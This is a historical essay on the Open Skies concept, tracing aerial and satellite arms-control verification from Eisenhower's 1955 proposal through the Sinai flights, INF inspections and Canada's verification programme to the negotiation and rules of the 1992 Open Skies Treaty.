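Sputnik crossed the United States without permission, so Eisenhower had to decide how to respond. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, he could accept a Soviet right to pass overhead or prepare to deny it by force. He accepted it, despite the misgivings of senior officers, because he thought, as in 1955, that the United States would gain more than it lost. Unlike the 1955 proposal, satellite overflight did not require a Soviet leader's signature. An American satellite returned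 its first photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, less than four months after the U-2 was lost.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, satellites raised τ, the chance of catching a cheat, without opening up the observed state. Two rivals that could see well enough from orbit had to satisfy only the model's first condition and could ignore the second, about what inspectors might learn. This worked for large, fixed objects such as missile silos, and the period's agreements mostly limited these.

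In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave satellite reconnaissance legal protection through a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. In both, each government promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or impede them through deliberate concealment. Neither text named satellites. American presidents avoided the subject in public until October 1978, when Jimmy Carter called reconnaissance satellites "an important stabilizing factor in world affairs", according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress.

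Moscow had thus agreed to tolerate photography of its missile bases, which Khrushchev had called spying. Unlike in 1955, the Soviet Union had its own satellites and could not easily have stopped the American ones. It also received limits on American weapons in return, close to the "balancing incentive" that Bundy had looked for in the original offer and not found. Under the SALT agreements, each side even made the other's satellite monitoring easier. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions that crews cut up retired bombers and left the pieces in the open, where satellites could confirm that the planes had been destroyed.

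### What satellites missed

Cloud was the most obvious weakness of satellites. Hall notes that RAND warned the Air Force about it in April 1951, in a report on a satellite with a television camera. Aircraft can fly under cloud, and by the 1980s they could also carry radar that imaged the ground through it.

Satellites also follow fixed orbits, so they may not be in the right place when something happens. Banner and colleagues give the example of Cuba, a long, narrow island running east to west, which American satellites crossed quickly from north to south. In October 1962 the United States therefore relied on aircraft. A U-2 took the first photographs of Soviet medium-range missiles being installed there, and low-flying jets then covered the launch sites in detail.

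Aircraft could also settle questions raised by satellite photographs. In January 1978 a satellite photographed crates coming off a Soviet freighter in Havana, and American analysts concluded that they held MiG-23 fighters. One version of the MiG-23 was an interceptor, but another could deliver nuclear weapons and would have broken a 1962 Soviet promise to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba. After crews unpacked the aircraft, American SR-71 spy planes flew over and confirmed that the fighters were interceptors, as Moscow had said. The flights cleared the Soviet Union of a violation, a use of inspection that Soviet critics of Eisenhower's proposal had had little reason to consider.

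The most important gap for the later history of Open Skies was that few countries had satellites. West Germany, Canada and Hungary had to rely on what a superpower chose to tell them, and the superpowers kept their best pictures secret. In September 1989 the Canadian foreign ministry estimated that aircraft could cover central Europe for a twentieth of the cost of an equivalent satellite system. Canada was promoting Open Skies by then, so the estimate may be too low, but most European governments could have afforded aircraft even at several times that cost. Governments could also use ordinary aerial photographs openly in a dispute over compliance without revealing secret technology.

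This may explain why nobody revived Open Skies in the 1970s, when relations between the superpowers were fairly good. They were best able to propose it to each other but needed it least. Small and medium-sized allies would have gained the most, but they had little chance of persuading Moscow on their own.

### Flights over the Sinai

The longest trial of aerial inspection in these years took place in Egypt. After the war of October 1973, Egypt and Israel agreed on 18 January 1974 to separate their forces in the Sinai desert and to have American aircraft monitor the separation regularly. A second agreement, in September 1975, made the flights a formal American commitment. Aircraft photographed the zones covered by the agreements from about 70,000 feet several times a month, and flew extra missions when Egypt, Israel or the UN force there asked for them.

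Under the first agreement, the UN force saw photographs only when one side produced them to support a complaint. The second gave it equal access, and Banner and colleagues report that this made its ground inspections much more accurate. Egypt and Israel could also fly their own reconnaissance aircraft as far as the middle of the buffer zone, on an agreed schedule. After the peace treaty of 1979, an American monitoring team added low flights, at 800 to 1,000 feet, over the two days before each scheduled ground inspection. A multinational force took over this work in 1982 and was still flying when Banner and colleagues wrote in 1990.

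The Sinai flights had several advantages that the 1955 offer lacked. They had agreed limits on troops and weapons to check. They covered a desert between two armies, so neither country had to open its whole territory. A third party, the United States, did most of the flying. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party can ease the transparency–security trade-off if both sides trust it to report violations and keep everything else to itself. The United States was hardly neutral, but both governments wanted it involved. The case shows that rivals can accept aerial inspection and find it useful, though the two superpowers could not easily have copied these conditions, partly because there was no obvious third party to fly over both Moscow and Washington.

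### Exercises in Europe

From 1973 to 1988, NATO and the Warsaw Pact held talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe. Aerial inspection came up repeatedly, but the talks ended without a treaty. The practical advance came from the separate Stockholm agreement of September 1986.

The inspecting and host governments had to agree on which aircraft to use for an inspection flight, but the inspectors decided where it flew. A representative of the host country accompanied them. The inspectors could bring binoculars and their own ordinary cameras, but the agreement made no provision for aerial cameras, radar or other sensors, so inspection flights mainly allowed a few officers to observe the ground by eye.

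This restriction made the flights less useful but easier to accept. Officers with binoculars could tell whether a division was on exercise or preparing to attack, but they could not bring home a detailed photographic survey of every base along the route. The Office of Technology Assessment calls what inspectors learn beyond an agreement's purpose "collateral information", and notes that a government may worry more about revealing it than about the cost of the flights.

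Still, the Soviet government had dropped its demand that disarmament accompany aerial inspection. The Stockholm agreement did not limit weapons, yet it let foreign inspectors fly over Soviet territory west of the Urals. Mikhail Gorbachev had by then been in power for eighteen months. The agreement's modest design must have helped, but Soviet negotiators had rejected very modest designs before, including the 1956 test area.

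### Missile factories and the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of December 1987 required much more intrusive inspection, because satellites could not reliably count the missiles it banned, which were small and moved around on vehicles, often at night. In the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the American government demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet negotiators refused, as their government had refused Eisenhower, because they expected the inspectors to study Soviet weapons in general.

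American officials then began to consider what would happen if Moscow said yes. Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Coe and Vaynman found that American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. American officials became less relaxed once they had to plan for real Soviet visitors, which partly answers the question Boulden left open about 1955.

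From 1986 the United States asked for less, proposing access to only one production plant, where the new sensor would check missiles as they left without exposing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but they judged that the remaining risk of detection was high enough, which is all that Coe and Vaynman's first condition requires.

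Soviet political leaders had come to distrust their generals' reasons for opposing inspection. Memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings indicate that the leaders expected the kind of visits then being proposed to embarrass the military but have little effect on the balance of power.

The design and the Soviet leadership both changed between the two rounds, so we cannot tell from the treaty how much each contributed to Soviet consent. The comparison is cleaner on the American side, because Ronald Reagan was president for most of the first round and all of the second. His government moved from a proposal it could not accept to one it could, so the better design clearly mattered there. In Moscow, new leaders were needed to ask whether the military's objections were true, and a narrower proposal probably made it easier for them to act on the answer. The two sides were still arguing over inspection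 in the last stages of the negotiation, after they had settled which missiles to eliminate.

### Canada builds a staff

Few governments without satellites spent much on verification. Canada did, for reasons that had little to do with Open Skies. Meyer (2016), in *Pierre Trudeau and the “Suffocation” of the Nuclear Arms Race*, traces the effort to a speech that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau gave at the United Nations in May 1978. Trudeau proposed to stifle the arms race by banning nuclear tests, flight tests of new missiles and the production of bomb material, and by cutting spending on new nuclear weapons. The superpowers largely ignored the speech. Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, thinks its most lasting effect was on Canada's foreign ministry, which began to hire and organise people for arms control.

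One of the early specialists, the military officer Ron Cleminson, wrote *A Conceptual Working Paper on Arms Control Verification* (1981) for the defence department. After Trudeau launched a peace initiative in 1983, the foreign ministry set up a Verification Research Unit, which Cleminson later headed. Outside government, a delegation from Science for Peace, a Canadian group that included the chemist John Polanyi, urged a parliamentary committee in 1982 to support a UN agency that would monitor the world by satellite.

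By 1987 the unit's catalogue of past proposals, External Affairs Canada's *Compendium of arms control verification proposals* (1987), had reached a third edition and filled three volumes. That year the ministry also published a study of the lessons of the Sinai, which described how inspection flights had worked in practice. The ministry's research programme funded outside work throughout the 1980s and 1990s, according to its successor, the International Security Research and Outreach Programme.

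The Canadian programme's best-known project was PAXSAT, a design for satellites that would verify arms control agreements on behalf of many countries. Researchers concluded that such a satellite could identify the type of another satellite in orbit, or of a weapon on the ground, with considerable certainty. The *Globe and Mail* praised the idea but asked why anyone should work out how to verify a ban on weapons in space when no treaty banned them. *PAXSAT*, a paper on the project, discusses this question. Canada never built the satellites, and the newspaper's doubt would look justified if the programme had produced nothing else. But the money also supported people who knew about sensors, treaties and inspection, and who could turn to another subject when one came up.

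The UN institute and the Canadian unit began the study by Banner and colleagues before Bush first spoke about aerial inspection in May 1989. They chose the subject because aircraft seemed a promising alternative for countries without satellites. The study covered cameras, infrared sensors, radar, aviation law and the practicalities of taking survey aircraft abroad. When Noble needed ideas for the new president, he could ask the Canadian unit.

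### A name, a design and people who knew the subject

The name "Open Skies" was short and linked to a popular president, which was enough to keep it in circulation. Rostow used it as the title of his 1982 book, and the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2010) describes the concept as dormant, "although periodically discussed".

The evidence that anyone preserved the design is much weaker. Some features of the American plans of 1955 to 1957 did return, such as host-country officers on board and ground teams that worked alongside the aircraft. Boulden calls the Stockholm rules similar in theory to the earlier scheme, but the negotiators at Stockholm may not have consulted it, since anyone who plans flights over a suspicious country will soon think of putting that country's officers on the plane. The basic idea also had more than one origin. A UN commission reported in the late 1940s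 that international control of atomic energy would require aerial surveys. The old plans were also out of date, because they assumed film cameras, while designers in the 1980s could choose among infrared sensors and several kinds of radar. Canada's foreign ministry produced a new paper on the equipment in 1989, *Open skies working paper*, which suggests that the ministry had no finished plan it could reuse.

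A few people spanned the whole period. Andrew Goodpaster, the aide who took notes for Eisenhower at Geneva, sat on an advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's work on verification after the revival. Most of the specialists who were ready in 1989 had learned their trade elsewhere. Allen Banner had spent more than fifteen years working with images from civilian and other survey aircraft, and his co-author Keith Hall had installed sensors on aircraft around the world. A growing commercial industry had developed these skills for its own use. Jones, who later wrote a history of the treaty, was a contractor for the Canadian unit by 1991. Their expertise did not come from the Quantico panel. Canada had brought much of it together in a programme about five years old when Bush took office.

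## What brought the idea back in 1989 and carried it to signature

In February 1989, Bush went to Ottawa on his first trip abroad as president and asked Mulroney how the United States should deal with Moscow. Gorbachev had recently drawn wide public attention. The previous December, he had told the UN that he would unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw substantial numbers of troops and weapons from Eastern Europe, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Security Directive 23*. Bush's advisers disagreed about how to respond. According to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*, Scowcroft ordered a new study of Soviet policy and ruled out a summit until it was ready, because he expected a summit to give Gorbachev a propaganda victory.

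The delay made Bush look passive. Boulden writes that the public saw creative proposals and major concessions from Moscow, while Washington only reacted. NATO was also approaching its fortieth anniversary and, according to Barua's review of Jones's book (2016), badly wanted something to show the public.

### Two groups of officials with the same idea

After Bush's visit, Noble's bureau worked with the defence department on its revision of Eisenhower's plan, which now covered both alliances. In early April, Noble presented it to officials at the State Department, the National Security Council and the Pentagon. He remembers this as "like pushing on an open door". In early May, Mulroney came to Washington to open the new Canadian embassy and suggested the idea to Bush. He used the arguments his officials had prepared and added that Gorbachev might make the proposal if Bush did not.

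Noble quotes the American reactions from Bush and Scowcroft's joint memoir. Scowcroft thought the proposal "smacked of gimmickry", while Bush agreed that it was "old hat" but considered it a "no-lose proposition".

American officials may have been receptive to Noble because they were already considering the idea. Dunay and Spitzer (2004), in *Open Skies*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, write that the new administration ordered the National Security Council staff to review possible arms control and confidence-building initiatives, including Open Skies. The staff first thought of it as an arrangement between only the United States and the Soviet Union, and Mulroney drew Bush's attention to the value of including both sides' allies.

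The two accounts are compatible, though neither shows who first thought of reviving the idea. Canada probably contributed more to the form of the proposal than to its revival. Without Mulroney, Bush might still have proposed observation flights, but perhaps only to Gorbachev. Smaller countries, which turned out to have the strongest reasons to want a treaty, would then have had no part in the negotiations.

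Bush wanted a proposal that spring because he needed an initiative, and he chose Open Skies partly because officials in two capitals remembered it and could make a case for it. They did not have a finished plan. By Noble's reckoning, Bush gave his speech only three days after meeting Mulroney, and he left the "necessary operational details" to a future meeting. Dunay and Spitzer find that the American government had worked out little beyond what Bush said. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library lists a presidential directive on Open Skies dated 22 June, almost six weeks after the speech.

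Jones writes in his book that in 1989, as in 1955, a small group of presidential advisers imposed the idea on an unwilling bureaucracy, and that the political needs of the moment had much to do with it. This seems to conflict with Noble's warm reception at the Pentagon in April, but the officials he met then only had to say whether they liked the idea and did not yet have to plan for Soviet crews flying over American bases with cameras.

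### From Texas to Jackson Hole

Bush announced the proposal on 12 May. Noble recalls that the American press hardly noticed, but the *Los Angeles Times* put it in a headline that day and listed it first in its *Highlights of Bush Speech*. Joe Clark, the Canadian foreign minister, evidently thought the proposal needed more support, and in June he published "Don't Dismiss Open Skies" in the *New York Times*. He argued that only large countries had satellites, and that every party to an agreement on armies in Europe would have to assure its public, on its own judgement, that the others were complying.

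Canada was the only NATO ally that had heard about the plan before the speech. NATO leaders met at the end of May and, in Noble's account, endorsed the plan unanimously. Their statement called the proposal important but promised "careful study and wide-ranging consultations", which Dunay and Spitzer read less favourably, as a complaint that Bush had not consulted anyone.

Noble left the summit to brief officials in Eastern Europe. The Hungarians were enthusiastic, because taking part would show their independence from Moscow. The Czechoslovaks were willing to consider the idea. Soviet officials were the most sceptical, as the comment in *Pravda* had suggested, and asked why Canadians were explaining an American proposal.

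Officials in Washington spent the summer deciding how much exposure the United States could tolerate. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would not put secret programmes at unacceptable risk, so the United States adopted 52 flights a year as its opening figure. They had examined American secrets more carefully than Eisenhower's advisers did before Geneva.

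The allies then argued among themselves, and the Americans largely prevailed. The American government wanted one alliance to observe the other. France wanted each state to take part individually, and pointed out that the Warsaw Pact countries leaning towards the West might be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. It also wanted to admit countries outside the alliances, such as Sweden and Switzerland.

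Dunay and Spitzer think the American and Soviet governments found it easier to agree with each other than with their allies. Moscow wanted an arrangement between alliances because it would help hold the Warsaw Pact together. Washington did not want to provoke Moscow by challenging the Pact too early. Both governments were also used to settling such matters between themselves. On 22 and 23 September, James Baker, the American Secretary of State, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They accepted Open Skies in principle and agreed to attend a conference.

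### NATO's terms and a flight over Hungary

NATO's foreign ministers approved a paper on the "basic elements" of the scheme in December. Noble says Canadians drafted it. NATO (1989) called a country's willingness to let others fly over it "a highly significant political act" in itself.

The paper was far more specific than Eisenhower had been at Geneva. An observing country would give 16 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived and file a flight plan within six hours after landing. The host would then have 24 hours to check the route for safety and search the aircraft for forbidden equipment. In all, the host would have 40 to 46 hours' warning of a flight but would know the route for only the last 24. Host officials would be on board and could move freely around the cabin. The aircraft could not circle over one place. Every country, however small, would accept at least one flight every three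 months.

One rule barred countries from flying over their own allies. Hungary could therefore have inspected Belgium but not Romania or the Soviet Union, roughly as the French had warned. The NATO governments had struggled so much to agree on the paper that they were reluctant to change it.

Hungary meanwhile offered its airspace for a demonstration. On 6 January 1990 an unarmed Canadian military aircraft flew over the country, after crossing Czechoslovakia with that government's permission. A Warsaw Pact member had let a NATO aircraft inspect its territory before any treaty required it to. Hungary was supposed to fly over Canada in return but could not do so immediately because it lacked a suitable aircraft. Boulden reports that the Soviet Union might have had to make the flight on its behalf.

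### Ottawa and Budapest

By the time the conference opened in Ottawa on 12 February 1990, the Berlin Wall had fallen and most of the communist governments in Eastern Europe had lost power. The foreign ministers of the two alliances were meeting together for the first time, and they spent much of their two days on matters other than Open Skies. The two German states and the four wartime Allies agreed on how to negotiate German unification, and Baker and Shevardnadze agreed on troop levels in Europe.

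The Soviet delegation had spent a month negotiating a common Warsaw Pact position and made concessions to its allies to get one. Dunay and Spitzer write that after presenting it, the Soviet diplomats returned to their earlier views on several disputed points. The allies also returned to their own earlier views. Noble, who led the Canadian delegation, remembers every Warsaw Pact minister except perhaps the Bulgarian distancing himself from the Soviet position.

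Boulden, writing that year, thought the delegates in Ottawa had made considerable progress on a joint draft. But Dunay and Spitzer report that only the group working on legal questions produced results, and those were on fairly simple matters such as when the treaty would enter into force.

The second conference opened in Budapest on 23 April. The organisers had asked foreign ministers to keep 11 and 12 May free for a signing ceremony on the anniversary of Bush's speech, but the delegations gave up this deadline within two weeks. The Soviet side now accepted radar on the aircraft, as long as its images were low-resolution. The American side began to abandon the idea of a treaty between alliances, partly because of what it was hearing from new Eastern European leaders such as Václav Havel and Lech Wałęsa. The delegations ended the conference without setting a date for another.

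### What the two sides disagreed about

The NATO and Soviet delegations began far apart on nearly every important issue, according to FAS's *The Open Skies Treaty* (1996), a briefing for the US Congress. The table compares their opening positions with what they eventually agreed.

| Dispute | NATO | Soviet Union | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight quotas | About 150 flights a year over each alliance | 30 a year over each alliance, with no more than half over one country | A quota for each country: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and up to 12 for the others |
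| Aircraft | The observing country brings its own | The host country supplies it, or all use a common fleet | The observing country brings its own unless the host insists on supplying one |
| Sensors | Everything except equipment for intercepting signals | Optical cameras only | Optical and video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, with limits on detail |
| Images | Each alliance decides how to share its own | A common centre gives every party access | Any party can buy the images from any flight |
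| Closed areas | None, except for flight safety | Large areas closed for national security | None, except for flight safety |

The dispute over flight quotas was partly about each country's size. The United States would accept 52 flights a year and proposed 110 for the Soviet Union, which had more than twice as much territory. The Soviet counterproposal was that neither country would have to accept more than 15. When the delegations dropped the alliance framework in late 1990, the United States asked the Soviet Union to accept 52 as well, and Moscow offered 25. It agreed to 52 only after the coup. Russia then argued that it should accept only 40 because it was smaller than the Soviet Union had been. It had about 76 percent of Soviet territory, and 76 percent of 52 is almost exactly 40. The negotiators settled on 42.

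Soviet officers feared that a Western plane might carry hidden sensors, so they wanted the flights to use a Soviet plane. They had made the same demand in the 1950s, according to Jones. In November 1991 the Soviet delegation offered to open the whole country to flights if it could supply the aircraft and the sensors. NATO preferred its own planes but accepted. Moscow had also wanted a minimum height for flights over cities and nuclear power plants. FAS gives this height as 10,000 feet, while Dunay and Spitzer give it as 10,000 metres, more than three times as high.

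NATO's list of sensors gave Moscow reason to worry because it included spectrometers and air samplers, which could help to show what a factory was making inside. NATO eventually dropped them, and Moscow accepted infrared and radar. The two sides also differed on resolution, the smallest gap at which two objects still appear separate. NATO had proposed 7.5 centimetres for cameras and 3 metres for radar, while the Soviet Union wanted 30 centimetres and 10 metres. The negotiators settled on 30 centimetres for cameras and 3 metres for radar. American officials said that a photograph at 30 centimetres would let an analyst tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one model of tank from another.

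The Soviet proposal was the more open of the two on sharing images. Wallner writes in *Das Open Skies Regime* that it was mainly the United States that wanted to use its superior sensors freely without sharing the sensors or the data outside NATO. Moscow's allies objected and demanded the same technology for everyone, so the negotiators limited the aircraft to equipment that every party could buy. The flights could then reveal less about the host, but the images were easier to share because they would not give away the abilities of secret American sensors.

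The Soviet Union also demanded, as it had in 1955, that the flights cover American bases in other countries, such as Japan and the Philippines. These countries were not taking part in the talks, and no participant could consent for them. Dunay and Spitzer suspect that Soviet opponents of Open Skies were behind the demand, which Moscow dropped late in the talks.

### Tanks beyond the Urals

After Budapest, diplomats turned to German unification and to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which would limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The United States and Canada tried to include aerial inspection in the treaty and estimated that flights could replace 25 to 30 percent of ground inspections. NATO proposed rules for the flights in June 1990 and the Warsaw Pact in August, but neither draft covered who would supply the aircraft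 or which sensors they could carry. The negotiators dropped aerial inspection rather than delay the treaty, but promised to add it later.

The day before the CFE treaty was signed in November 1990, the parties exchanged lists of their weapons, and the Soviet list was surprisingly short. The Soviet army had moved some 57,300 pieces of heavy equipment, including 16,400 tanks, east of the Urals, where CFE inspectors had no right to go. Most of the other parties had no satellites to monitor the equipment there. The dispute took more than half a year to settle. Moscow promised to report where the weapons were and not to build a strategic reserve with them, but inspectors could not check.

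Flights over the whole Soviet Union could reach this equipment, so Open Skies now had a practical use that Bush had not mentioned in Texas. This also gave Soviet generals another reason to resist. Dunay and Spitzer think the chance to fly over the United States and Canada made up for that, because Soviet strategists valued such flights highly and had no other way to get them. Khrushchev had shown little interest in the same opportunity in 1955.

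The talks continued informally during the pause. NATO governments softened their positions on data sharing, sensor performance and who supplied the aircraft. According to Barua, smaller European countries did more than the United States to bring this about. In August 1990 Baker and Shevardnadze agreed that the sensors should work in all weather. In May 1991 Hungary and Romania, neighbours with a difficult relationship, signed their own Open Skies agreement.

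That summer Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the German foreign minister, wrote to his Soviet counterpart proposing that the talks resume. He wrote on behalf of the Western European Union, a defence organisation that Moscow found less objectionable than NATO. He had also earned some trust in Moscow during the negotiations on German unification. But the two sides were still far apart.

### The coup and the last six months

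In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Gorbachev and failed within days. When delegates met in Vienna in early September for an exploratory session, the Soviet team still had no new instructions, but it was so sure they were coming that it spent the week discussing where the Soviet position might change. It also did not object to finishing the treaty by March 1992, when an East–West security conference was due to meet in Helsinki.

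Formal negotiations resumed in November, and by Christmas the delegates had drafted about a third of the text. Then the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia took over its seat, but the negotiators also wanted Belarus and Ukraine to take part, since aircraft flying between Russia and the rest of Europe would mostly have to cross one of them. One delegation objected that neither state yet belonged to the wider security conference, so the Canadian chairman suspended the formal sessions and held informal ones until both joined in January. Turkey and Greece also quarrelled over whether Cyprus could participate.

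The March deadline kept the negotiations moving but left parts of the treaty unsettled. The delegates had not agreed on how to test whether a camera complied with the 30-centimetre limit, so they left this to a commission that would meet after the signing. Jones regards the number of substantive questions left open as a weakness of the process, though he accepts that a deadline may be the only way to finish. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

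### Did the presidents overrule their agencies?

Jones is probably right that Bush had to overcome his own agencies on sensors. Wallner also describes an American wish to keep a technical advantage, but the treaty gave everyone equal equipment. Dunay and Spitzer, however, attribute NATO's softer line mainly to reduced fear of the Soviet Union and experience from the CFE talks. Bush had little need to overrule his agencies on the number of flights over the United States, because they had said in 1989 that they could accept 52 a year and the treaty set the number at 42.

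The claim needs more qualification for Gorbachev. He supported Open Skies in principle from September 1989, yet Soviet negotiators kept refusing the quotas and territorial access that NATO wanted for almost two years. They conceded both within about three months of the coup. This supports Jones's view that the obstacle was inside the Soviet government, but also suggests that Gorbachev's support was not enough while opponents of the treaty kept their posts.

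Jones's own book contains a similar story about 1955. A former Soviet ambassador to Washington recalled that Khrushchev thought Eisenhower was bluffing, since Congress would never let Soviet planes fly over the Capitol. Khrushchev apparently considered exposing the bluff by accepting the offer, but his colleagues refused to allow American planes over Soviet territory. The ambassador was writing many years later, but if he was right, Khrushchev too was less free to decide than he had seemed at the buffet in Geneva.

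The change of personnel seems to explain the timing of the 1991 concessions better than Soviet weakness does, though weakness could also have played a part, since the country was breaking up. Moscow had let the talks lapse for more than a year after Budapest without obvious harm to itself, so it could apparently still refuse to make concessions. Russia was even weaker in early 1992, yet it bargained its quota down and kept the right to supply the aircraft. The limits on sensors and the rule on aircraft probably made the treaty easier for the remaining Soviet officers to accept, which is consistent with the transparency–security trade-off.

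### What the smaller countries wanted

Leaders in Washington and Moscow could unblock the negotiations, but they had their own satellites and so no pressing need for the flights. After Budapest, neither government seemed in a hurry. The Bush library's selective list of files shows a White House folder on Open Skies for every month from May 1989 to May 1990, but only four dated folders for the next fourteen months.

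Smaller countries kept the project going. Canada hosted the first conference, Hungary opened its airspace and hosted the second, and Germany pressed for a third. These efforts did not change the Soviet position before the coup, but they did change the agreement available afterwards. The Eastern Europeans refused to depend on Soviet technology or to be confined to flights over the West, which helped turn a plan for two alliances into a treaty that gave each state its own rights.

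When the parties later divided up the flights for the first year, almost all of them wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine. Only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, and they requested four flights.

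## How much of the 1955 plan was in the treaty, and what the treaty achieved

Eisenhower's offer was a short passage in a speech, while the 1992 treaty has more than 100 pages of rules. The Canadian government, one of the two governments that hold the treaty's official documents, publishes the text. The rules are easiest to understand by following a single flight, such as one Germany might have made over Russia when both were parties to the treaty.

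### One flight, from notice to photographs

The process started the previous autumn, when the parties divided up the coming year's flights. Each state had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept, and an active quota, the number it could make, which could not exceed its passive quota. According to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission in Vienna, the quotas reflect a country's area, population, and military, strategic and economic importance. Germany had to accept up to 12 flights, and Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42. No state could take more than half of another's quota, so the United States could not take all the flights over Russia. The treaty capped the first distribution at three quarters of the full quotas, which made 31 flights available over Russia and Belarus. Other states received 28 of them, including eight for the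 United States and three for Germany.

Germany had to notify Russia at least 72 hours before its team arrived. The notice listed the crew, the aircraft, the airfield and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge it and to say whether it would supply the aircraft itself.

Suppose Russia let the Germans bring their own plane, and they landed at Kubinka, near Moscow. They had 96 hours from their scheduled arrival to finish the flight. Russian officials first checked the covers over the camera openings. The covers could be removed only from the outside, so the crew could not have taken photographs on the way in. Under the treaty's annex on pre-flight inspections, up to ten Russian inspectors could then spend eight hours searching the plane for hidden devices and checking that its cameras matched a set the parties had already certified. They could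 use X-ray and ultrasound equipment.

The Germans revealed their route only after they reached the airfield, at least 24 hours before take-off. From Kubinka it could be up to 5,000 kilometres long and could cover any point in Russia, even where the airspace was normally closed as hazardous. The plane could not circle over one spot or come within ten kilometres of the border with a country outside the treaty. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, but no change could prevent the Germans from observing a place. If the two sides had not agreed within eight hours, Germany could cancel without the flight counting against its quota.

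Russia therefore knew at least four days ahead that a plane would fly, about twice the warning NATO had proposed in 1989, but it might learn the route only a day ahead. That was enough time to put a new weapon in a shed, but hardly enough to hide a division gathering for an attack.

At least two Russian monitors and an interpreter flew with the Germans, and a larger aircraft carried one more monitor for each sensor station. The crew could not transmit pictures during the flight. After landing, they sealed the film in front of both sides, and whichever country developed it had to let two officials from the other country watch. Germany kept the negative, and Russia could have a complete copy. Within a week of leaving, Germany sent all the parties a report signed by both countries, and any party could then request copies of the pictures.

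### Enough to tell a tank from a truck

The treaty permits four kinds of sensor. Ordinary and video cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. To certify a camera, the parties fly it over a row of black and white bars on the ground, and the narrowest bar visible in the photograph gives the resolution. A camera records finer detail when it flies lower, so the test also sets the minimum height at which it may be used.

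A battle tank is roughly 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, it appears about 23 units long and 12 wide, enough for an analyst to distinguish its turret and hull from a truck's cab and load bed. At the 7.5 centimetres that NATO originally wanted, it would be about 93 units long, and its fittings might reveal the model. On the radar image, it would be about two units long. A government that fears an attack mostly needs to know how many tanks are gathering and where, and 30 centimetres is enough for that. Finer pictures would reveal more about the equipment without adding much warning.

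The limit did not address the old Soviet complaint that flights would find targets, because a photograph sharp enough to show a tank also shows a runway and its position.

The sensors meant to make the flights useful in all weather hardly mattered in practice. In 2021 the parties were still using only ordinary and video cameras, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, so clouds could still spoil a flight.

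### When the host supplied the plane

If Russia had chosen to supply the aircraft, the Germans would have arrived without any sensors of their own. This option dealt with the old Soviet fear of hidden equipment that even a long search might miss.

It also meant that the Germans had to trust cameras Russia had installed. The treaty therefore requires a host's aircraft to carry every permitted kind of sensor at nearly the best permitted quality, although it relaxed this rule for the first few years. Up to five German inspectors could examine the sensors beforehand, and Germans could sit at each sensor station during the flight. If a Russian sensor failed and cut the flight short, Germany decided whether the flight counted against the quotas.

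Bell and Wier wrote in 2019 that no party had ever tried to use forbidden technology on a flight. The inspections may have deterred cheating, but the states best able to build secret sensors also had satellites, so they had little reason to risk it.

### The two plans compared

The 1955 column of the table combines Eisenhower's speech with the outline that the United States gave the UN that August.

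| | 1955 plan | 1992 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union | 24 signatories, later 34 parties |
| Blueprints | Each side hands over lists of its forces, bases and military plants | None |
| Ground observers | Teams at key points, working with the aircraft | None |
| Number of flights | As many as each side wants | Annual quotas, from 2 for Portugal to 42 for the United States |
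| Aircraft | The inspecting country's own, with a host representative on board | The inspecting country's own unless the host supplies one, with monitors on board |
| Sensors | Cameras, with no stated limits | Four kinds, all commercially available and limited in detail |
| Ownership of images | The inspecting country takes them home | Both countries get a set, and any party can request copies |
| Link to arms limits | None at first, but meant as a step towards disarmament | None of its own, but flights may help monitor other agreements |
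| Purpose | To prevent surprise attack and test inspection | To build confidence, help monitor arms agreements and manage crises |

The treaty kept Eisenhower's central principle that each country may photograph all of another's territory from the air. It also put the host country's officers on board, though that rule may not have come from the 1955 plan. The treaty dropped the plan's blueprints and ground teams, but these had counterparts in the CFE treaty's weapons lists and ground inspections. By 1992, all three parts of the 1955 package existed in Europe in some form, but under separate agreements.

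Almost everything that made the treaty workable was new, including the quotas, the sensor limits, the certification tests, the host's right to supply the plane and the sharing of images. Inspection and the host's right to supply the plane addressed the 1950s fear of hidden equipment. Including the NATO countries partly answered Bulganin's complaint about American bases abroad, since Russia could now fly over the ones in Germany or Italy, though not those in Japan.

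Bulganin had also argued that both countries were too vast to photograph usefully. The treaty allows cameras to cover 50 kilometres on each side of the aircraft, so the full annual quota of 42 flights, at 5,000 kilometres each, could photograph up to 21 million square kilometres. Russia's area is about 17 million. Cloud, overlapping routes and poor detail at the edges would reduce the coverage considerably, but the flights could in principle still photograph most of the country about once a year.

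The two most serious Soviet objections, the lack of disarmament and the danger of targeting, lost their force for reasons outside the treaty. By 1992 Moscow had obtained disarmament through the INF and CFE treaties, and satellites had photographed most of the targets. If the finished treaty had been proposed at Geneva in 1955, the Soviets would have raised the same two objections.

### Ten years to enter into force

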